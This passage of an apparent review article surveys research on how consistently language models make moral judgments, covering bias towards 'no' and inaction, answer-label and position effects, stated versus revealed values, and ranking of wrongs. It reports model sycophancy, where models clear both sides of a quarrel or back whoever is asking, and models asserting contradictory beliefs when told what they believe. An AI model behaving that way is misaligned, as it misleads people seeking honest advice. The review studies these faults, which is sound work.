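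The stories affected GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, less than the other models. They had no statistically significant effect on it in two of the three datasets, one of short everyday actions and one of Reddit conflicts. In the third, MoralChoice, unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral action in the clear-cut scenarios.

Tennant and colleagues used much stronger models and much milder material. Their simulated user presented a dilemma and then made small talk about the weather. Every model's average rating moved by less than 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Writing the small talk in capital letters made no difference. This is good evidence that the remarks did not push the models in one direction, but some individual verdicts could have reversed in ways that cancelled out in the average.

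The two results are compatible. In the MoralChoice test, the small models read a story that was often much longer than the dilemma, then had to answer in at most three tokens, with no room to reason. The frontier models could think first and write at length. When Shaw and colleagues turned on reasoning in their small models, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and made some of them more sensitive to it.

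The reasoning of one small model, Qwen3-4B, suggests a partial explanation. After a story about an untidy roommate, its reasoning raised the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood and so might act differently. The model was predicting what the user would do instead of deciding what they should do, and a bad mood is mostly irrelevant to the latter.

Neither study tested emotional stories on frontier models, so such stories might still affect them. This matters because people who ask for moral advice often begin by describing a bad day.

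### Changes that should alter the verdict

A model can pass all these tests if its verdicts depend too little on what the text says. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested for this by making small changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning. They altered a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 short descriptions of behaviour. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

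| Original → altered | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and tried to locate its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Took a shortcut on → ran on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

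People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average. The models' ratings moved less: 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on the results of psychology experiments.

Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that surprising words were not errors, which makes it less likely that a model took "shave" for a misspelling of "shame" and silently corrected it, as people sometimes do. Some of the altered items are strange, including one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, but the one about running a marathon to win is not, and GPT-4o-mini rated it almost as unethical as the scale allows.

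These results make high scores on paraphrase tests less impressive. A model that responds to the gist of a sentence, and not to the words that determine its meaning, will give the same verdict on most paraphrases, but also when one word reverses the moral question. If someone asked such a model to find the difference between two of their moral judgments, it might miss the one word that justifies treating the cases differently.

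All four models are old by the standards of December 2026, and the newer models that Tennant and colleagues tested do respond to relevant changes. When the user added a fact that counted against the model's advice, average ratings in everyday dilemmas shifted in the direction the fact supported by up to 0.66 on the two-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted least, by up to about 0.4. But these additions were often long and dramatic. In one conversation, a guest who had been thinking of exposing a resort's abuses reported that armed guards were searching everyone's devices. A model could easily respond to that and still miss a one-word change from "wrongfully" to "rightfully".

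Claude's smaller movement also doesn't necessarily mean it failed to notice the new facts. It told the guest to stay safe but still report the resort after getting home, and pointed out that each new message had raised the stakes in a way that excused doing nothing. A model that suspects a user of inventing facts to get a particular answer has a reason to give those facts less weight. In the dilemmas about AI agents, Claude's average rating moved by only 0.15 when the new fact favoured the action, although it responded more to facts against acting. It is unclear from the ratings whether Claude was cautious about risky actions, doubted the user's story or was just stubborn.

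## Separating a model's moral judgment from the form of its answer

Many tests of moral judgment require a one-word answer, such as "yes", "B" or "Case 2". These answers are easy to count, but a model may favour a particular word, letter or position on the page regardless of the dilemma. If the tester reverses the question, the same bias favours the opposite action, and the model appears to have changed its moral view.

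### Answering no to both questions

Suppose someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" ask about the same choice, so they should get opposite answers. A model has a yes-no bias if it tends to give the same answer, such as "no", to both questions regardless of what that answer means.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with models including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Most of the models, unlike people, were biased towards answering "no". On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between the two ways of asking was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior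 Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

The models also had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people. In problems that set self-interest against the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only meant carrying on as before.

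The two biases are easy to confuse. In the roommate example, staying on the call counts as doing nothing, so a model biased toward inaction would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Those answers are consistent, so a tester has to change what happens by default to detect omission bias. For example, if the call has not started yet, joining it is the action and staying with the roommate is the default.

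*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second. The eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of pairs.

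Because "no" always meant inaction in this test, a model that favoured saying "no" would score the same as one that favoured doing nothing. A third question, "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help to separate the two, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

A model that answered by coin toss would say "no" to both versions in a quarter of pairs and "yes" to both in another quarter. Gemma 3 12B clearly leaned toward "no", giving that answer twice in 55% of pairs and "yes" twice in only 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, at 6%, but it answered "yes" twice in 23% of pairs, so it was not especially consistent.

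These rates are also higher than they would be on more typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues used a model to answer in the style of five schools of moral philosophy and kept only the scenarios where the schools favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged about 30% double "no" answers on those scenarios, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all usable scenarios.

Answering "no" to both questions about the deer may not be inconsistent. Someone could think it wrong to overrule a friend who knows more about injured animals and has already decided what to do. That objection does not apply while the friend is waiting for instructions. The two questions about the call do not differ in this way, so yes-no bias is clearer evidence of inconsistency than omission bias.

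Models gave fewer double "no" answers on average when Lee and colleagues asked them to state a relevant moral principle before answering. But they also gave more double "yes" answers, so some of the improvement came from replacing a bias toward "no" with a bias toward "yes". Double "no" answers became more common when models were asked for a tentative answer, an argument against it and then a final answer, perhaps because a model that has already answered "no" tends to defend that answer.

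Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. As Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, but the original pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on psychology experiments, did not. Centaur is the more informative comparison because a pretrained model could appear unbiased if its answers were close to random. The results suggest that chatbot training caused the biases, at least in this family of models.

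### When a label looks like a value

A model that leans towards one label can also appear to have moral preferences that it lacks. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto asked models to choose between two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Takemoto used up to 50,000 scenarios per model to estimate nine preferences, such as whether a model would rather spare young or elderly people.

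Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got almost identical results. They then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly every response was either "(B)" or invalid, and almost all of the nine preferences reversed. When they kept the original labels but put "Case 2" before "Case 1", the model strongly favoured "Case 1", regardless of its content.

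A model's preference for one answer letter can look like a preference about age because Takemoto's scenarios did not divide the groups evenly between the two letters. Suppose option (B) spares the younger group in 60% of scenarios. A model that always picks (B) will spare the young 60% of the time, and one that always picks (A) will spare them 40% of the time, although neither considers age. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, they found that some models were choosing at random on several of the nine dimensions.

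The format mattered much less when the right answer was clear. In scenarios without a conflict of values, accuracy stayed high across the different prompts.

Similar effects occur outside moral questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, NeurIPS 2024) examined them in models' answers to surveys.

### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

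Suppose a model answers "no" to the prompt "Do you approve of this? Answer only with yes or no". It may disapprove of the action, or it may tend to choose the word "no" or the last option listed. Changing "approve" to "oppose" reverses the meaning of each answer. If the model still answers "no", something other than its moral judgment affected at least one answer, but the tester cannot tell whether it was the word or its position.

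*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses a set of questions designed to separate these effects. The questions cover twenty dilemmas, on topics such as assisted dying and redistribution. Each dilemma offers a cost-benefit option, which causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and an alternative that follows the rule. The study tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. It ran 1.35 million trials, most of them in July and August 2026. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

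The basic unit is a pair of questions that pose the same decision in opposite ways. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit course when "yes" endorses it, as in "Do you approve?" Let p₋ be the probability that it endorses the same course when "no" does so, as in "Do you oppose?" Huang then calculates:

- Stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- Bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Both z and b range from −1 to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 40% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Then z = 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3, a moderate lean towards the cost-benefit course, and b = 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, a strong bias towards answering "no". If that bias lowered the 40% figure as much as it raised the 90% figure, the model would endorse the course 65% of the time without it.

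A very strong bias can hide the stance completely. A model that answers "no" to everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so b = −1 and z = 0, whatever it would recommend in another format. More generally, |z| + |b| cannot exceed 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

To separate the effect of the word from that of its position, Huang asked each pair of questions twice, once with "yes" listed first and once with "no" first. The average of the biases under the two orders is the effect of the word. Half the difference between them is the effect of the position, which reverses when the order does.

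Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". The published figures imply a bias of about −0.48 when "no" came first. Averaging the two gives a word pull of −0.70 towards "no", and half the difference gives a position pull of −0.21 towards the last option. Both pulls were towards "no" when "yes" came first, but the position pull was towards "yes" when "no" came first, which partly offset the word pull.

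The word pull still combines two things, because "yes" is both a particular word and an affirmative verdict. Huang therefore had models answer "A" or "B", with "A" meaning yes and "B" meaning no, or the reverse. Combining the two verbs, the two meanings of the letters and the two orders gives eight versions of each question. A consistent model should give the affirmative answer in half of them, since anyone who affirms that they approve should deny that they oppose. A higher share shows a pull towards the affirmative verdict, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

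The table gives results for five of the models. Positive numbers are pulls towards "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

| Model and reasoning setting | Yes-no bias ("yes" first) | Due to the word | Due to position | Pull towards affirmative verdict (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
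| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias when it answered "yes" or "no". When it answered with letters, its pull was +0.42, which means it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. It often affirmed both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. A test that only reversed yes/no questions would miss this bias, though it would detect the one in Sonnet 4.5.

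One explanation is that Luna is biased towards affirming things but against the word "yes", and the two biases cancel out in a yes/no question. Another is that the pull only arises when Luna has to answer with a letter. The letters are also not entirely neutral, because the prompt still defines them with the words "yes" and "no".

### How far to trust the decomposition

Luna's pull appeared with all five pairs of labels that Huang tested in full, including numerals and Chinese words, at each of three reasoning settings. But it depended on the verbs "approve" and "oppose". When Huang instead reversed the whole question, as in the example of leaving or staying on the call, the pull with A/B labels fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which Huang could not distinguish from zero. A pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" then appeared, where there had been almost none.

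When identical prompts were rerun, Luna gave the same answer only 86% of the time, but its average stance barely changed, so noise probably does not explain the +0.42 shift. The shift therefore describes Luna's answers to one kind of question, and may not reflect a general tendency to agree.

Answering "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" is consistent if a model is neutral, but Huang's results with letters are evidence against neutrality as the explanation for Sonnet 4.5's answers. A neutral model should also choose the letter for "no" both times, but Sonnet 4.5 gave affirmative and negative answers about equally often when it answered with letters. It tended to choose B, whichever answer B stood for. The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are uncertain because only 43% of its planned sets of yes/no answers and 46% of its planned sets of letter answers were complete enough to use,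 and the usable letter sets covered only 11 dilemmas.

Neutrality cannot explain Luna's answers at all, since someone who is neutral would not affirm both approval and opposition.

Reasoning helped some models more than others. Sonnet 4.5's overall bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with thinking on. Luna's overall bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, but its pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.22 as effort increased. Measuring only the overall bias would have suggested that reasoning had no effect on Luna. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort nearly eliminated the position pull but left the word pull at about −0.16. Low settings often made no difference to how much a model reasoned. For example, Sonnet 5 at low effort produced no reasoning on 99% of calls.

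Newer models do not all share the bias towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Sonnet 5 leans slightly towards "yes", and so does GPT-5.4 mini when it reasons. A correction that worked for one model could therefore make another's results worse.

### A steadier judgment underneath

To learn whether the models had a stable view behind these answers, Huang also asked them to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The main measure combined 24 versions of the rating question, which varied the wording, the scale, its direction and which course the model rated. The graded stance, θ, is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the rule-following course, and ranges from −1 to 1.

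The ratings were much steadier than the yes/no answers. After Huang removed the variation expected from chance, the typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. In the most striking case, Sonnet 4.5 without thinking answered "no" to nearly everything when "yes" came first, which hid a large difference between its judgments of two dilemmas. Its ratings put θ at −0.95 for a Robin Hood dilemma and +0.60 for one version of an assisted-suicide dilemma.

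Huang then removed the fixed answer options and asked 21 of the configurations to state in their own words what they would do. Two model judges from different developers recorded the course of action chosen in each answer. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same answer. Identifying the decision in an answer is much easier than judging whether an answer complies with a long specification, a task on which Zhang and colleagues' judges often disagreed.

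Free-text decisions agreed well with the graded ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the 21 configurations, and equally well with the stance Huang calculated from the balanced two-option questions. The correlation with the ratings shows that when a model rates the cost-benefit course more highly in one dilemma than in another, it also tends to choose it more often there. The two formats could still give different verdicts on the same dilemma, because a model could rate that course a little more favourably in every dilemma than its decisions imply. Most of the dilemmas come from published studies, so the models may have seen them in training and have steadier views on them than on an unfamiliar family quarrel.

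The format matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a formula:

p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m is how far the format pushes the answer, and s is how gradually the answer changes from one verdict to the other as θ changes. If m and s are both 0.2 and θ is 0, the model endorses the cost-benefit course 73% of the time with one form of the question and 27% with the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The push is the same size in both cases, but it rarely changes the verdict when the model has a strong view. A test made up of easy cases can therefore make a model look more robust to format than it is.

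Huang checked this account by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. The formula predicted an average word pull of −0.44, close to the observed −0.49, but it predicted answers to individual dilemmas poorly, with a correlation of only 0.20.

### Asking once

A stable stance is little help to someone who asks only once. In the earlier example, the model endorses a course 40% of the time with one question and 90% with the other. A user who asks "Do you approve?" will hear "no" 60% of the time and conclude that the model is against the course, while a user who asks "Do you oppose?" will hear "no" 90% of the time and conclude that the model is for it. Asking the same question a hundred times and taking the majority answer would not help either user, because each repetition has the same bias.

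The best remedy is to ask what to do and let the model answer in its own words. Many people who want moral advice already do this, so results from forced yes/no answers probably overstate how often the answer format misleads them. But the models that Tennant and colleagues tested still leaned towards whichever reason came last, even though they answered freely. Software that uses a model to approve or block content often needs a yes or no, so the developer can ask the question in both directions and send the case to a person if the answers conflict.

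The same bias could distort tests of whether models detect contradictions. When Gokul and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a plain yes or no on whether documents conflicted, it found only 1% of the contradictions. It may have missed nearly all of them, or it may have tended to answer "no" regardless of the documents. Asking in other trials whether the documents were all compatible would help distinguish these explanations. A model that missed the contradictions should answer "yes", while one biased towards "no" would often still answer "no".

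## Whether models hold one position across principles, cases and opposing sides

A model that gives the same verdict however a question is worded can still hold views that conflict. It might rank truthfulness above kindness and then recommend a white lie, or tell each person in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Researchers look for these conflicts by asking different questions whose answers should agree. Answers can disagree without being inconsistent if the questions differ in a morally relevant way, the model was forced to choose between options it considers equal, or the prompt asked it to argue for one side.

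### Principles and cases

In 2024, Nunes and colleagues reported that language models show "moral hypocrisy", which *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments. More recent work compares the values a model ranks highest when asked in general terms (its stated preferences) with the values it favours when choosing in particular situations (its revealed preferences).

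Mahajan and colleagues compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. Earlier researchers had drawn these values from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the stated ranking, Mahajan and colleagues asked each model to compare the values two at a time. For the revealed ranking, they had each model choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas and scored the values by wins and losses, much as chess ratings score players. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

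The correlation depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When they had to pick a side every time, it varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7 for Llama and generally rose for other models too. When the models could give these answers in the dilemmas as well, it fell to around zero or below for many of them.

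The rise suggests that much of the original gap came from forcing models to choose between values whose priority depends on the case. The later fall is also weak evidence of inconsistency, because some models gave few decisive answers in the dilemmas, and a ranking of 16 values based on a handful of choices is mostly noise.

Even a well-measured mismatch would not prove a contradiction, because a general ranking of values normally allows exceptions. To find a contradiction, a tester would have to ask the model whether its principle applies to the dilemma and whether anything in it justifies an exception.

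Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of principles in its system message before showing it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models. The reminder may have failed because a ranking alone does not determine, for example, whether a large loss of privacy outweighs a small gain in truthfulness.

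More capable models were more consistent between their stated principles and their choices in dilemmas (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but only when they could answer "depends" to the abstract questions and not to the dilemmas. The correlation was slightly negative when models had to choose every time, so these results do not establish that more capable models follow their stated principles more often.

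### Condemning a judgment like one's own

Another way to test whether a model applies its own standards is to have it judge someone who reasons as it does. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) took a 2019 experiment on people and repeated it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first asked the models about a man and a woman who worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. Both models answered that the man was more likely to be the pilot. Later in the same conversation, Vitali and Banaji described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a "Person X" who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor.

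The models rated this statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every quality and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were between 3 and 4. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models are hypocritical in the same way as people, but more so, because the models condemn someone for the same kind of statistical reasoning they had just used themselves.

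The two cases differ in a relevant way, however, because in another of the experiments the models almost always estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is right, anyone who performs surgery and is either a doctor or a nurse must be a doctor. If p is the chance that a person is a doctor before we learn about the surgery, and d is the share of doctors who perform surgery, then by Bayes' rule the chance afterwards is pd / (pd + (1 − p) × 0), which equals 1 whenever p and d are above 0. The man and the woman are then equally certain to be doctors, so Person X is wrong by the models' own estimates.

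People allowed for some nurses performing surgery, so their estimates made it more likely that Person X was right, and the charge of hypocrisy fits them better than it fits the models. The models are still open to some criticism, because Claude gave the lowest possible rating for fairness and justness every time, though a mistake about probability is not obviously unjust. A better test would have Person X make only the claim the models had made, that the man is more likely to be the pilot when nothing else is known.

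### Ranking moral wrongs

If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A should be worse than C, a property known as transitivity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps choose a military target. Striking target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would destroy a religious site. The system would violate transitivity if it judged A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

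No set of numbers can express how bad each strike is, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The system also has no stable choice, because it would switch from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, each time to avoid the worse of the two.

The test used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, none of them in military scenarios. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Seven descriptions form 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which wrong was worse. The researchers prepared six groups of descriptions, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models, or 60 sets. The researchers could read the probability that a model assigned to each answer,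 so they did not have to repeat the questions.

If we count the more probable answer as the model's choice, 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking and 24 (40%) did not. GPT-5.2 had the most sets that fitted, with 10 of 12, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 with 9. Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast had a combined 17 of 36.

These choices are far from random. Seven items have 5,040 possible rankings, but 21 two-way choices can come out in 2,097,152 ways, so random choices would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time. The test is strict, because a single cycle among three wrongs makes the whole set fail. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 49%, that counts as a cycle, although the model may see little difference between A and C. The wrongs described in each group were roughly similar in severity, and the prompt did not let a model call two of them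 equally bad, so some failures may be due to indifference.

Because the same seven descriptions appear throughout a set, a relevant difference is less likely to explain conflicting answers. If a model confidently ranked three of the descriptions in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, its answers would be inconsistent.

Wasson and colleagues also considered whether a model might switch between several consistent rankings, like a person who sees merit in more than one moral outlook. A model that did this and always picked A over B and B over C would always pick A over C too. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed a test based on conditions like this one.

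The order of the two descriptions had a large effect. Reversing it changed the ranking, or the cycles that made a ranking impossible, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This figure somewhat overstates the effect, since it includes cases where two neighbours in the ranking only swapped places. But some of the changes were drastic. In one of Grok's groups, physical care fell from the worst violation to the second least bad, and the two rankings differed on 18 of the 21 pairs. For each of those 18 pairs, Grok chose the description in the same place, first or second, both times, even though the order had been reversed. Both sets of answers still passed the transitivity test, so passing it is weak evidence that a model is ranking moral values at all.

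When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They regard this ranking as an artefact of averaging, partly because the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of those models' individual sets. That criticism is fair for averages across different descriptions, but averaging the two orders of the same pair, as in Huang's balanced questions, is a sensible way to cancel position bias and could reveal a real ranking that the bias had hidden. Averaging only the two orders within each group would help to show whether the ranking is real. The two ends of the ranking may also reflect severity, because human raters considered the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts in every group.

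All five models answered without reasoning, since the method depends on the probabilities of the first word. The researchers left out Claude because it does not provide these probabilities. Models that reason before answering may be more consistent, but this method can't test that.

### Telling both sides they are right

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's viewpoint rewrites told only one person's side of a conflict. A harder test is to let the other person tell the story. A model that finds whoever is asking blameless may be showing moral sycophancy, siding with a user's moral view or interest because it is the user's.

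*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,591 conflicts from the same Reddit forum. In each case, the forum had judged the poster not at fault, and GPT-4o had judged that the other person clearly was. GPT-4o then rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models read the two versions separately and had to answer "YTA" (you're the asshole) or "NTA" (not the asshole).

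On average, the models answered "NTA" to both narrators in 48% of pairs. The average was 23% for the four commercial models and 62% for the seven open-weight models, and individual models ranged from 15% to 68%.

A model can clear both people without contradicting itself. In many quarrels nobody behaves like an asshole, and the forum has a separate verdict for that, which the models could not give. The researchers chose conflicts with a clear wrongdoer, so clearing both people was probably a mistake in most cases, but a model could make that mistake by consistently applying a standard that is too lenient.

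The two versions also contained different facts. Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If a rewrite left out the worst thing the narrator did, "NTA" may be the right answer to the rewritten post.

The rewriting instructions may have caused another problem, because they required GPT-4o to replace "Am I the asshole" with a question about whether "this person" was the asshole "for doing this to me". In the published examples, the question is about the new narrator. But in any post where GPT-4o followed the instruction literally, the question in both versions would be about the same person, and a consistent model should clear that person both times.

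Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy by retelling the stories in the third person. If models were clearing people because those people were the user, the rate at which they did so should have fallen a lot. But it only fell from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. These models seem either to be lenient in general or to believe whichever side of the story they hear, rather than to be flattering the user. Believing one side too readily is still a serious fault in an adviser.

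When the models could answer at length, they validated both narrators' feelings or perspectives in 60% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than clearing both narrators of blame, since two people in a quarrel can each have good reason to be upset.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the one-word test on newer models with 1,000 of the pairs. They used both the programming interfaces (APIs) that most researchers use and the chatbot websites that the public uses. The table compares their results with the earlier results for models from the same developers.

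| Earlier model | Cleared both sides | Newer model | Cleared both sides (API) | Cleared both sides (website) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The newer models did not do consistently better. Small differences between the two studies mean little because they used different samples of pairs, but DeepSeek's API rate clearly rose. For the other three developers, the models cleared both sides about twice as often on the websites as through the APIs, so most published tests may underestimate how often ordinary users receive such answers. Chance does not explain the gap, since three separate runs on the websites gave the same result for 91% of the pairs. Websites often add their own instructions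 to the model, such as to be warm and supportive, but Klem and Peters could not determine whether these caused the difference.

Reasoning may help models stay consistent. Wang found that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for V3, though 49% is still higher than the API results for the newer Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models. Klem and Peters kept reasoning off or low for the three models where they could control it.

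### Arguing both sides of a public controversy

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested consistency on public controversies. A model turned controversies described on Wikipedia into about 115,000 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks the tested model to explain why it believes sweatshops are bad for workers overall, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development. A model judge scored how far the two answers agreed, and the researchers converted the average score to a scale from 0 to 100.

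Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 69 for consistency and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68. Most other models scored much lower, including GPT-4o at 25, GPT-5 at 26 and DeepSeek-R1 at 13. Refusals could inflate these scores, because refusing both prompts counted as perfect consistency and refusing one earned 50 points. Gupta and colleagues say that refusals account for much of the variation between models. About 30 of Haiku's 69 points came from refusals, but refusals do not explain Claude's lead, because the published figures imply that on pairs where the model refused neither prompt, Haiku averaged about 71 and Sonnet 4 about 69, compared with 25 for GPT-4o. Claude may be even more consistent than this suggests, because the judge scored test pairs written to agree completely at only 82 on average.

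A model can score low without having contradictory views. "Explain why" is a request for an argument, and a debating coach can write a good argument for either side without believing both. OpenAI's specification says that its models should be able to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, so the GPT models may have scored low partly because they were trained to do this.

But the prompts contain the words "you believe", so they are not requests for the best case that somebody else could make. A model that writes in its own voice that sweatshops harm workers overall, and elsewhere that they benefit workers overall, has made two claims that cannot both be true. It could instead have attributed the same arguments to the people who hold those views. This mistake resembles failing to challenge a flawed premise, because the model accepts a belief that the prompt attributes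 to it.

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 27, slightly above GPT-5, though Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, up from 55 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score from 25 to 49 but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

A fairer test of a model's own view would not tell it which side to take. For example, a tester could ask "Do sweatshops do workers more harm than good?" in one conversation and "Do sweatshops do workers more good than harm?" in another. Neither question asks the model to argue for one side, so such a request could not explain conflicting answers.

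## Whether models notice their own inconsistencies

A model can notice a conflict between two of its answers by comparing them if both are in the same conversation. If the earlier answer is missing, the model can only judge the question again and see whether it gets the same result. Explaining why a verdict changed is a separate ability, because the cause may be something the model never considered, such as the order in which two options appeared. People also have trouble with each of these tasks.

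### People who defend the opposite of what they said

Choice blindness is failing to notice that a choice attributed to you is the opposite of the one you made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time.

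Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page back, the slip came off and revealed statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance ought to be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two reversed ones.

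Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Independent raters judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants noticed reversals more often when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

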